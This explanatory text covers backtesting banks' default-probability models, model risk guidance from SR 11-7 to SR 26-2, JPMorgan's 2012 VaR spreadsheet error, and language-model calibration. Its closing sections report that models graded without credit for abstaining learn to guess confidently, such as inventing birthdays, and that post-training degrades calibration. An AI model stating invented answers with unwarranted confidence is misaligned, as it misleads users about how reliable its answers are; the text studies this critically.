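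Banks must also state what share of their lending, measured by risk-weighted assets, the tested models cover. Risk-weighted assets equal 12.5 times the capital that the formula requires, so risky loans count for more than safe ones. Without this share, a bank could publish results only for its best models and leave readers to assume that the others perform as well. This share differs from the share of assets under the IRB approach. HSBC, for example, uses that approach for 84% of its corporate risk-weighted assets, but its CR9 table excludes specialised lending, such as loans to finance a single building or power plant.

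In a separate table, banks must explain any gaps between PDs and default rates over at least the last three periods. CR9 has no pass mark and no equivalent of the VaR multiplier, so a bad row does not automatically raise the bank's capital requirement. The consequences depend on the bank and its supervisor. ING, for example, says it recalibrates or redevelops models that perform poorly in backtesting.

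### Seventeen defaults in a thousand

Suppose a bank gives 1,000 borrowers a PD of 1% and 17 of them default. It expected ten. If the PD is right and the defaults are independent of each other, the chance of 17 or more is

$$P(D \ge 17) = \sum_{k=17}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{1000-k} \approx 2.6\%.$$

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, uses a close relative of this calculation. Its method is the Jeffreys test, and the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) explain how to run it. The test starts with a standard assumption that favours no particular default rate (the Jeffreys prior) and updates it with the year's results. After $D$ defaults among $N$ borrowers, the plausible values of the true rate follow a beta distribution with parameters $D + \tfrac12$ and $N - D + \tfrac12$. The bank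 reports how much of that distribution lies below its PD:

$$p = F_{\text{Beta}\left(D+\frac12,\;N-D+\frac12\right)}(\text{PD})$$

In the example, the distribution centres on about 1.75%, and only about 2% of it lies below 1%. A low $p$ is therefore evidence that the PD is too low. The test is one-sided, like the VaR backtest.

Banks run the test on the whole portfolio and on each rating grade. If a bank had 20 independent grades with accurate PDs, and each had the full 5% chance of failing that the test's threshold allows, the bank would have a 64% chance of failing on at least one. Banks test the final PD, after adding any safety margins and applying the regulatory minimum. These adjustments can let a poor model pass, so a pass is weak evidence that the model forecasts well.

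The ECB collects other evidence on that, which readers of CR9 do not see. Its *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require all significant banks to report validation results for every approved internal model of credit, market and counterparty risk. Banks report the AUROC of their ratings, the measure of resolution from the first section, and compare it with its value when they developed the model. Their validators also grade each model overall from 1 to 4. The worst grade means that the model's faults could change risk-weighted assets by 10% or more.

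### Recessions and correlated defaults

The Jeffreys test assumes that borrowers default independently, but a recession or a fall in house prices hurts many of them at once. The data therefore provide much less evidence than the number of borrowers suggests. The next table repeats the example using the model of correlation behind the Basel capital formula. Its last two columns show how many defaults would justify rejecting a 1% PD at the usual 5% level, and how often that rule would lead to rejection if the true PD were 2%.

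| Correlation $R$ | Chance of 17 or more defaults if the PD is right | Defaults needed to reject the PD | Chance of catching a true PD of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 16 | 85% |
| 4% (Basel's value for credit cards) | 14% | 23 | 34% |
| 19% (Basel's value for companies with a 1% PD) | 18% | 39 | 15% |

If defaults were uncorrelated, a bank that reports half the true PDs would probably fail the test within a year, but with the correlation that regulators assume for companies, it will pass in about six years out of seven. Basel's correlations are deliberately cautious, and lower ones would restore some of the test's power, but even a correlation of 4% removes most of it. Adding borrowers barely helps, because they all face the same economic conditions in a given year.

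Correlation also makes a good year less informative. At a correlation of 19%, a portfolio with a true PD of 1% has about five defaults per thousand borrowers in its median year, and the average is ten only because a few years have far more. HSBC had 148 corporate defaults against a predicted 320, which is close to what accurate PDs would produce in an ordinary year. The historical default rates are better evidence that the bank's PDs are cautious, since they are below the PDs in every corporate band.

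But five years of history may not contain a recession. Suppose 0.6% of a bank's borrowers default in eight years out of ten and 2.6% in the other two. The long-run average is 1%, and the rules are meant to have banks use this average as the PD so that capital requirements do not swing with the economy. The bank's PD will then look much too high in the eight good years and much too low in the two bad ones. A five-year average taken entirely from good years will be 0.6%, and a bank could use it to argue for lower PDs just before the next recession. Some banks instead adjust their PDs to current conditions, and HSBC's retail models combine the two approaches. PDs that follow current conditions should match each year's defaults more closely, but a reader comparing two banks' tables has to know which kind of PD each one uses.

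### Portfolios with almost no defaults

Banks and other financial institutions rarely default. Global Credit Data's *PD and Default Rate Report 2026* (2026), which pools records from more than 50 banks, covers about 70,000 of these borrowers from 2007 to 2024. Their default rate was 0.17% a year, even though the period includes the financial crisis. At that rate, a lender with 541 such borrowers would expect about one default annually.

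HSBC's table listed 541 bank borrowers at the start of 2025. None defaulted, and the historical default rate is zero in every band. The PDs predicted 2.6 defaults, more than half of them among eight very weak borrowers. If those PDs were right and defaults were independent, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing none. So the result shows neither that the PDs are too high nor that they are accurate.

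Setting the PD to zero would be absurd, since it would imply that the bank needed no capital. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the highest PD that remains reasonably compatible with the data. If none of $n$ borrowers defaulted, and the bank wants 90% confidence, it solves

$$(1-\text{PD})^n = 0.10.$$

Any higher PD would have made a year without defaults less than 10% likely. To use more of the data for each grade, the method assumes that the bank has ranked its grades correctly. In one example, there are 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, with no defaults. Grade A is the safest, but the data don't rule out a PD as high as those of B and C. In this worst case all 800 borrowers have the same PD, so the bank uses all 800 to calculate the limit for A. It uses the 700 in B and C for B, and only the 300 in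 C for C.

| Grade | Borrowers used | Upper limit, independent defaults | Upper limit, 12% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| B | 700 | 0.33% | 0.96% |
| C | 300 | 0.76% | 1.89% |

Correlation between defaults raises the limits to two or three times their previous level, because a year without defaults may just have been a good year for all borrowers. The confidence level matters even more. For grade C with independent defaults, the limit is 0.23% at 50% confidence and 2.28% at 99.9%. The right confidence level can't be determined from the data, so the estimate largely reflects how cautious the bank or its supervisor wants to be. The method deliberately overestimates PDs, by less as evidence accumulates, so its estimates are not calibrated in the ordinary sense. Banks must disclose how they set PDs for such portfolios, so readers can at least see that the estimates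 rest on judgment rather than measurement.

### Evidence that banks understated PDs

The best evidence on bias comes from Germany, where banks began adopting the IRB approach in 2007. They moved their portfolios to it in stages, so at any given time a bank's PDs affected its capital for some loans but not for others, which remained under the standardised approach. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used loan-level records from this period and found that banks systematically underreported the risk of loans under the IRB approach, and that banks with more to gain underreported more. A 2016 working-paper version put the gap between PDs and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. It also found that banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk.

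The years after 2007 included a severe recession, when even honestly estimated long-run PDs would have been too low. The comparison between the two groups of loans matters because the recession hit both, but banks had a reason to report low PDs for only one. The interest rates are also hard to explain as an innocent forecasting error, because they show that banks had information about the risk that did not reach their regulatory estimates.

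*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids the problem of the economic cycle by comparing different banks' PDs for the same borrower in the same year. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, known as a syndicated loan, and each estimates the borrower's PD separately, so any difference between the estimates must come from the banks. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs, and the same bank reported lower PDs when it had less capital. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, so they seem to have lost resolution as well as calibration. The study cannot establish which bank's PD was correct, because it compares the estimates only with each other. But innocent disagreement about a borrower should not depend on how badly a bank needs to reduce its capital requirement.

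The Basel Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large banks rated the same governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. These differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points, although the effect was within one point for 22 of the 32 banks. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than the two academic studies provide, because borrowers of this kind rarely default and honest banks could disagree with so little data.

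These findings came from confidential supervisory data on individual loans and from the Basel Committee, which could order banks to rate a common set of borrowers, rather than from CR9 tables. Readers of Pillar 3 reports cannot examine individual loans or compare banks' ratings of the same borrowers, because each table groups thousands of borrowers together and covers a different portfolio. European supervisors now routinely compare banks using common borrowers, and the EBA (2026) has published the results of its 2025 exercise, which covers low-default and high-default portfolios.

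### Inspections and floors

The ECB responded by inspecting the models themselves. Its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which ran from 2016 to 2021, carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The inspectors found more than 5,000 shortcomings, and the resulting corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models in the review. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models if they fixed the faults. Since the inspectors had access to the data and the code, they could find problems that a year of defaults would not reveal. However, Esposito (2026), summarising an EBA paper on more systematic backtesting of default probabilities, reports that inspections of individual banks use a great deal of resources and lack transparency.

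The Basel Committee placed less trust in the models. Its 2017 reforms raised the minimum PD for most borrowers from 0.03% to 0.05%, and to 0.10% for credit-card customers who carry a balance from month to month. HSBC now lists these floors beside its retail models. The reforms also stopped banks from using their own estimates of LGD, the share of a loan that a default would cost, for lending to other banks and large companies. Banks can still estimate PDs for these borrowers, but supervisors set the LGD.

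A PD floor can make calibration worse. If each borrower in a group has a 0.01% chance of default, a bank that must use 0.05% will overstate its expected defaults fivefold. Regulators accept this error because such a small PD is almost impossible to verify. At 0.01%, a bank with 5,000 borrowers would expect one default every two years, and it would need decades of records to distinguish that from one default a year.

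The reforms also included an output floor, which limits the total benefit a bank can get from its internal models. Once the floor applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standardised formulas would produce. A bank with $100 billion under those formulas and $60 billion under its own models would have to use $72.5 billion. The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

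The output floor works even if nobody can prove that a PD is wrong. It reduces the reward for understating risk, and once it binds, lowering PDs further saves the bank no capital. But it treats a bank whose PDs are low because its borrowers are safe the same as a bank that has understated its risks, and it removes part of the financial reward for building a more accurate model. Both banks must still publish CR9, but a real difference between them may take a full economic cycle to appear there.

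## Independent challenge of bank models, from 2011 to 2026

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can take years, and a bank may rely on a faulty model the whole time. US supervisors therefore also want banks to have qualified people check a model for faults before and during its use. The standard text was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its number, SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. It remained in effect for fifteen years.

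SR 11-7 covered far more than the models used to set capital. It defined a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition included models used to value bonds, inform business strategy or check whether traders have kept within their limits. Such models can do harm if they contain errors, or if a bank uses a sound model for a purpose its designers never considered.

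### Three kinds of evidence about a model

Suppose a bank builds a model of mortgage defaults from ten years of loans to salaried employees. Under SR 11-7, its validators should gather three kinds of evidence.

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design. Validators read the documentation and examine the reasons for the method and the choice of variables. They might ask whether those ten years included a recession, and they can ask before the bank has made a single loan with the model.
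- **Ongoing monitoring** checks that the bank still uses the model as intended and that its products, customers and markets have not changed too much. If the bank starts lending to self-employed people, the validators should notice that the model has no experience of them. They can also compare its estimates with those of another model.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares estimates with what then happened. Backtesting is one form of it. The test period must lie outside the data that the developers used, and its length must match the forecast's.

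A bank needs all three because outcomes alone can mislead. A model that predicts loan defaults can pass its tests during several good years, but a validator who examines its design can see that the data contain no recession. For this reason, the Federal Reserve called validation an important check in calm periods. A plausible design can also be wrong, which only outcomes will show.

The bank sets its own limits of acceptable error, but must do so in advance, so that it can't look at the results first and then choose a limit the model meets. This is looser than the Basel backtest, where supervisors fixed the number of exceptions. When results consistently fall outside the limits, the bank should adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. If there is too little data for a proper test, it should inform senior managers and consider restricting the model's use, adding a safety margin or relying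 partly on other methods. It should review every model at least once a year.

### Competence, independence and standing

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, meaning critical review that gets a model's faults fixed. In 2011 the agencies wrote that it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". In their 2026 version they ask for expertise, independence and organisational standing, which are much the same.

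Each prevents a different failure. Suppose the mortgage model underestimates defaults among the self-employed. A reviewer without technical competence will not notice. A competent reviewer who reports to the head of mortgage lending may notice but keep quiet, because a lower estimate helps the boss lend more. An independent expert may write a frank memo, but if the lending business can ignore it, the bank will keep using the faulty model.

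Competence and independence can conflict, since the people who understand a model best are often the ones who built it. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally supposed to have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it was found valid. Developers and users could still do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further checks. The agencies also proposed judging validation partly by what the bank did about the problems that reviewers found.

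### JPMorgan's new VaR model in 2012

JPMorgan Chase had a separate group of model reviewers, and SR 11-7 was nine months old, when problems began at the bank's Chief Investment Office in January 2012. The office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion that year on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Rival traders nicknamed one of its London traders the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The bank's task force published its account in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own in March.

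The portfolio had a face value of $51 billion at the end of 2011 and $157 billion three months later. In January the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. Managers temporarily raised the limits while they waited for approval of a new VaR model, which the office expected to give lower figures. The reviewers approved it at the end of the month. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach ended while the positions kept growing.

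The model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One step measured how much a company's hazard rate, an estimate of how likely it is to default, had changed. If the rate moved from $h_1$ to $h_2$, the modeller intended to divide the change by the average of the two, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

$$\text{intended: } \frac{h_2-h_1}{(h_1+h_2)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } \frac{h_2-h_1}{h_1+h_2}$$

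For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula gives 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 4.8%. It divided by the sum of the two values instead of their average, which halved every movement and made the market look half as volatile. VaR rises in proportion to volatility, so the error could have halved the VaR of any position it affected. The task force could not determine how much of the actual fall in VaR the error caused. It may not have affected every instrument, and its effect on the estimated correlations may have offset part of the reduction.

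A reviewer could have seen that something might be wrong without finding that formula, because the new model halved VaR overnight on the same positions. But according to the task force, the reviewers never compared its results with the old model's, reasoning that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. They asked for only limited backtesting and did not analyse the results properly. The modeller had never built a VaR model before and reported to the trader who had asked for the new model. The investment office, which was over its limit, pressed for a quick decision, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result.

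The reviewers identified the manual spreadsheets as a source of errors. They still approved the model on the condition that the office automate the process, and nobody checked whether it had done so.

The reviewers' independence, competence and standing were all weak, but standing seems to have failed most clearly. The reviewers were formally independent, since they did not work for the investment office, and they were competent enough to see the danger in the spreadsheets. But they lacked the authority, or perhaps the will, to withhold approval until someone had removed it. Weak independence could also be to blame, because people under pressure from the business are not fully independent wherever they sit in the organisation. A lack of competence is the weakest explanation, since comparing two numbers for the same portfolio takes little expertise.

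On 13 April JPMorgan told investors that the office's average VaR in the first quarter had been $67 million. On 10 May, after going back to the old model, it revised the figure to $129 million. These were 95% VaRs, so losses should have exceeded them on about one day in twenty. If the higher figure was right and daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would have exceeded $67 million on about one day in five. A backtest would then have found about four exceptions in the first month instead of the expected one, which is strong evidence of a bad model, but comparing the two models would have given a warning on the first day.

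A correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers generally responded by disputing the measure or raising the limit. Still, the new model ended the one breach that had reached the bank's most senior executives. In September 2013 four US and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in total.

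### What the 2026 guidance kept and changed

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three kinds of evidence. A comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), shows that the new guidance omits most of the earlier detail.

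| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method with statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory behind it | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and purely rule-based software are out |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
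| Independence | Detailed advice, such as tying pay to the quality of validation | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Board of directors | Approves the policies and reviews them annually | No specific duties |
| Departure from the guidance | Formally allowed, but the text referred to "supervisory expectations" | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |

A bank can now match its effort to a model's importance, which the agencies call materiality. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A bank might thoroughly test a model that predicts defaults on $50 billion of mortgages, but do little more than list and monitor one that predicts queues at its branches.

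The agencies also wrote that good validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. JPMorgan's case partly supports this, because the bank had the right structure but the review was poor. But separate reporting lines protect reviewers from pressure, and JPMorgan's reviewers gave in to it even with that protection. Another passage allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if its business need is urgent, as JPMorgan's traders would certainly have said theirs was. The bank must then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and add controls, such as limits on use.

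Because the definition of a model no longer includes simple arithmetic, banks don't have to validate thousands of ordinary spreadsheets. The worst known error in JPMorgan's VaR model was a mistake in division, but the model would still qualify because it applied statistical theory.

The largest legal change is the sentence on supervisory criticism. If a bank skips validation for two years, an examiner cannot criticise it merely for departing from SR 26-2. Under a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The examiner therefore has to connect the missing validation to a danger to the bank, which is easier after a loss than before one. Separate, binding rules require validation at banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Otherwise, the 2026 text leaves each bank considerable discretion.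 Sullivan & Cromwell expect the changes to reduce the compliance burden, but advise banks to keep protections in proportion to their risks.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI takes actions on a user's behalf. The agencies want banks to rely on their general risk management for both. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a bank that estimates the chance of default with a neural network should validate the network under SR 26-2. But the guidance does not apply if a loan officer asks a language model for the same probability, even though the two estimates could lead to the same lending decision and the bank could check both against defaults in the same way.

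The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew the agency's examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The OCC also wrote that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

### Models whose code the bank cannot see

Banks buy many of their models. In 2011 the agencies expected banks to validate purchased models to the same standard as those built in-house. They advised banks to get evidence of the model's development from the vendor, validate the model independently and plan for the vendor's failure or withdrawal. The 2026 guidance allows for vendors keeping their code, data and methods secret. The bank, or an outside party it hires, should still learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and should keep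 comparing the model's results with actual outcomes. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the guidance no longer explicitly requires contingency plans.

Outcomes analysis is the most useful of these tools because it needs only the model's outputs and the bank's own records. Suppose a vendor's fraud model gives each of 2,000 payments a 10% probability of fraud, so the bank expects 200 to be fraudulent, but it later finds 290. If the payments are independent, chance would rarely move the total more than about 27 from 200, so the model clearly understates fraud among this bank's customers. The bank can raise the probabilities itself, and SR 26-2 explicitly recognises such adjustments to a vendor model's output.

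The bank still doesn't know why the model is wrong. The vendor may have trained it on customers in another country, or criminals may have changed their methods, and the right correction depends on the cause. The test also applies only to the version that produced those 2,000 probabilities. If the vendor updates the model the following week, the bank has to collect new evidence, and it may not know about the update.

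This approach also puts the whole duty of validation on the buyer. If fifty banks use the fraud model, each should validate it, and the vendor owes them only what their contracts require. Repeating the work has some value because the model may be accurate for one bank's customers and inaccurate for another's. But fifty banks examining the model from outside will learn less about its design than one qualified reviewer with access to the code. The duty falls on banks more because supervisors have power over them than because anyone judged buyers to be the best validators.

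The Federal Reserve also wants banks to consider the combined risk of their models, because models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time. A bank that builds its customer service, fraud checks and loan summaries on one company's language model would face this risk, though the 2026 guidance does not apply to such a model.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a separate document, Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), for the AI that SR 26-2 leaves out. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term includes ordinary customer-service chatbots. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

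The framework guides examiners and sets no requirements for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported. Examiners should look at how AI changes the risks they already examine, such as credit losses or breaches of consumer law, rather than treat it as a separate risk category.

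A system's risk depends more on the consequences of its failure than on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. A bank may need tighter limits on what a system can do alone, more human oversight and more independent validation when a failure would do more harm.

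The framework's sixteen components include model risk management, performance monitoring, testing, and internal audit and independent challenge. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some existing principles of model risk management may be useful, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. Reasons to do so include how fast the system changes, how far the bank depends on a vendor, and non-determinism, meaning that the same question can produce different answers. The rigour and independence of testing may likewise depend on how important the use is.

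Validators of a non-deterministic model have reason to ask it the same question more than once. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a single trial has a 10% chance of revealing a wrong answer, while ten independent trials have a 65% chance of revealing at least one. A validation plan designed for a conventional loan-default model would not need repeated trials, because such a model returns the same estimate for the same borrower every time.

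None of the sixteen components specifically covers calibration, although a bank could test it under model risk, monitoring or testing. The word "calibrated" appears in Morrison Foerster's summary of the sections on human oversight and monitoring, but there it means that a bank may adjust its controls to the stakes. The monitoring section also suggests that banks track both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This would be useful in a calibration test, because an average calibration error can easily hide a small group of dangerous, confident mistakes.

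### Broader definitions in Britain and Canada

Britain's PRA published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models for capital, but they cover all of those banks' models. The PRA's definition of a model is nearly the same as SR 11-7's, but it also includes models with qualitative outputs. A language model that writes a credit assessment can fall within this definition even if it never produces a number. The PRA also wants banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods, which the US agencies have excluded. It wants each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

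Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has gone further on AI. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, names AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Institutions must rate the risk of each model, and the rating determines how closely they review and monitor it.

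Neither regulator sets a minimum standard for calibration, so a British or Canadian bank still chooses its own tests and thresholds. A Canadian bank that adopts a language model will have to include it in its existing system of inventory, review and monitoring, whereas a US bank first has to decide what system applies.

### Do examiners already have what they need?

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, acknowledged in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (September 2026) that the recent US federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI. He argued that examiners can still act because they already have tools to make sure that these systems operate safely.

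Much of SR 11-7 supports that position. An examiner can ask who reviewed a language model, whether that person could have blocked it, and how its answers compared with the facts. None of these questions depends on the technology. Examiners have also started asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three leading US regulators, including the Fed, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

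American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI without setting out what should replace the old expectations. Examiners will still ask each bank to explain its testing and its effective challenge, so banks have to guess what a good answer would be. The piece also recalls that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors. JPMorgan's reviewers in 2012 are a similar case, and they were working with the same template that examiners would now apply to AI.

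Another objection is that these validation methods are technically hard to apply to general-purpose models. Conceptual soundness is hard to judge when the bank cannot see how the vendor trained the model and even the vendor cannot fully explain how it reaches an answer. Monitoring depends on a defined purpose, but staff can put a general-purpose model to a new use by typing a different request. Outcomes analysis is the easiest to apply, because a bank can choose one task, collect several hundred answers with the model's stated confidence, and compare them with what turned out to be true. Since calibration varies with the task, the bank would have to repeat this work for each use and each new version of the model.

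## GPT-4's calibration chart and what developers have published since

A bank that buys a language model can only test it from outside, but the developer can test it before release and publish the results, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report included two calibration charts based on multiple-choice questions with four options. OpenAI took the model's confidence from the probability it gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and compared that with how often the letter was right. One chart covered GPT-4 after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the other covered it after post-training, which turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration worse.

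Calibration is easiest to test on single-letter answers, because each answer can be written only one way. The charts did not cover long answers or the confidence that GPT-4 stated in words. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) applied a similar method to practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, they were right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. This test was also limited to multiple choice, because measuring calibration in longer answers was still an open research problem.

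### Why post-training can damage calibration

Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule. For each piece of text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. Suppose a model gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln 0.9 - 0.3\ln 0.1 \approx 0.76,$$

whereas a probability of 70% would bring the loss down to 0.61. Training changes the model in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it tends to remove consistent overconfidence.

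Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this argument precise for whole texts. (Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.) Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some chosen probability. Their measure of miscalibration is

$$\delta = \bigl|\hat p(A) - p(A)\bigr|,$$

where $\hat p(A)$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in $A$ and $p(A)$ is the share of training text that does. If the model's output falls in $A$ too often, scaling down all those probabilities would reduce the loss. A model whose loss is already as low as possible must therefore have a $\delta$ of zero. This is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns only one probability threshold.

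A pretrained model can have this property and still make many mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid those mistakes by answering "I don't know", but its output would then no longer resemble its training data, in which people usually state the date. Some change to the pretrained model's probabilities is therefore desirable, and developers should not treat the original chart as an ideal to restore.

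The damage to calibration comes from training goals that don't reward accurate probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated, and both had been trained with proper scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities. The third version was significantly miscalibrated. It had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. DPO trains a model on which answers people prefer, not on how likely they are to be right, so it does not stop the model from giving 95% to an answer that deserves 70%.

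The same paper found that even pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when their answers were grouped by meaning instead of exact wording. GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical questions, which might suggest that calibration improves with size, but those two models also differed in their training.

The conversational format may contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. A model may therefore be poor at checking its own work.

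Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also complicate any repeat of the 2023 test. By the time such a model writes "B", its reasoning has usually already reached that answer, so the letter's probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this in a small reasoning model that answered 63% of questions correctly. The probabilities of its answer tokens were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

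Developers may be able to restore some of the calibration lost in post-training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the pretrained model as a reference to correct the post-trained model's confidence. Anyone can try this with open models, but if a company keeps its pretrained model private, only that company can do it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

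Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better even when the question is a stranger's birthday and $p$ is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

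They propose a penalty for wrong answers, tied to a confidence threshold $t$ that the question states openly. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention zero, but a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.) The table shows the average score from answering, which the model should compare with zero for abstaining.

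| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (lose 1) | Threshold 75% (lose 3) | Threshold 90% (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The grading method can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, and the other guesses and gets ten right. Ordinary grading puts the guesser ahead by 70 points to 60. With the 75% threshold, the guesser loses 90 points for its 30 wrong answers and finishes on −20, while the model that abstained still has 60.

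Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. The researchers want the benchmarks that developers already compete on to penalize wrong answers. They think a separate test of invented facts would do little if guessing still raised scores on all the others.

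Stating the threshold matters because the best amount of caution depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits one test will be too cautious or too bold for another. When the threshold is stated, a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

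The mathematics shows that ordinary grading favours guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from benchmarks. A developer can reward abstention in training regardless of how public tests are graded. A model that does well on tests with a stated confidence threshold might also behave differently in ordinary use, since few people tell a chatbot how sure it must be before answering. Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, because penalties based on real harm would have to differ for each use and group of users.

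### Training that rewards accurate confidence

The same incentive appears more directly in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on knowledge.

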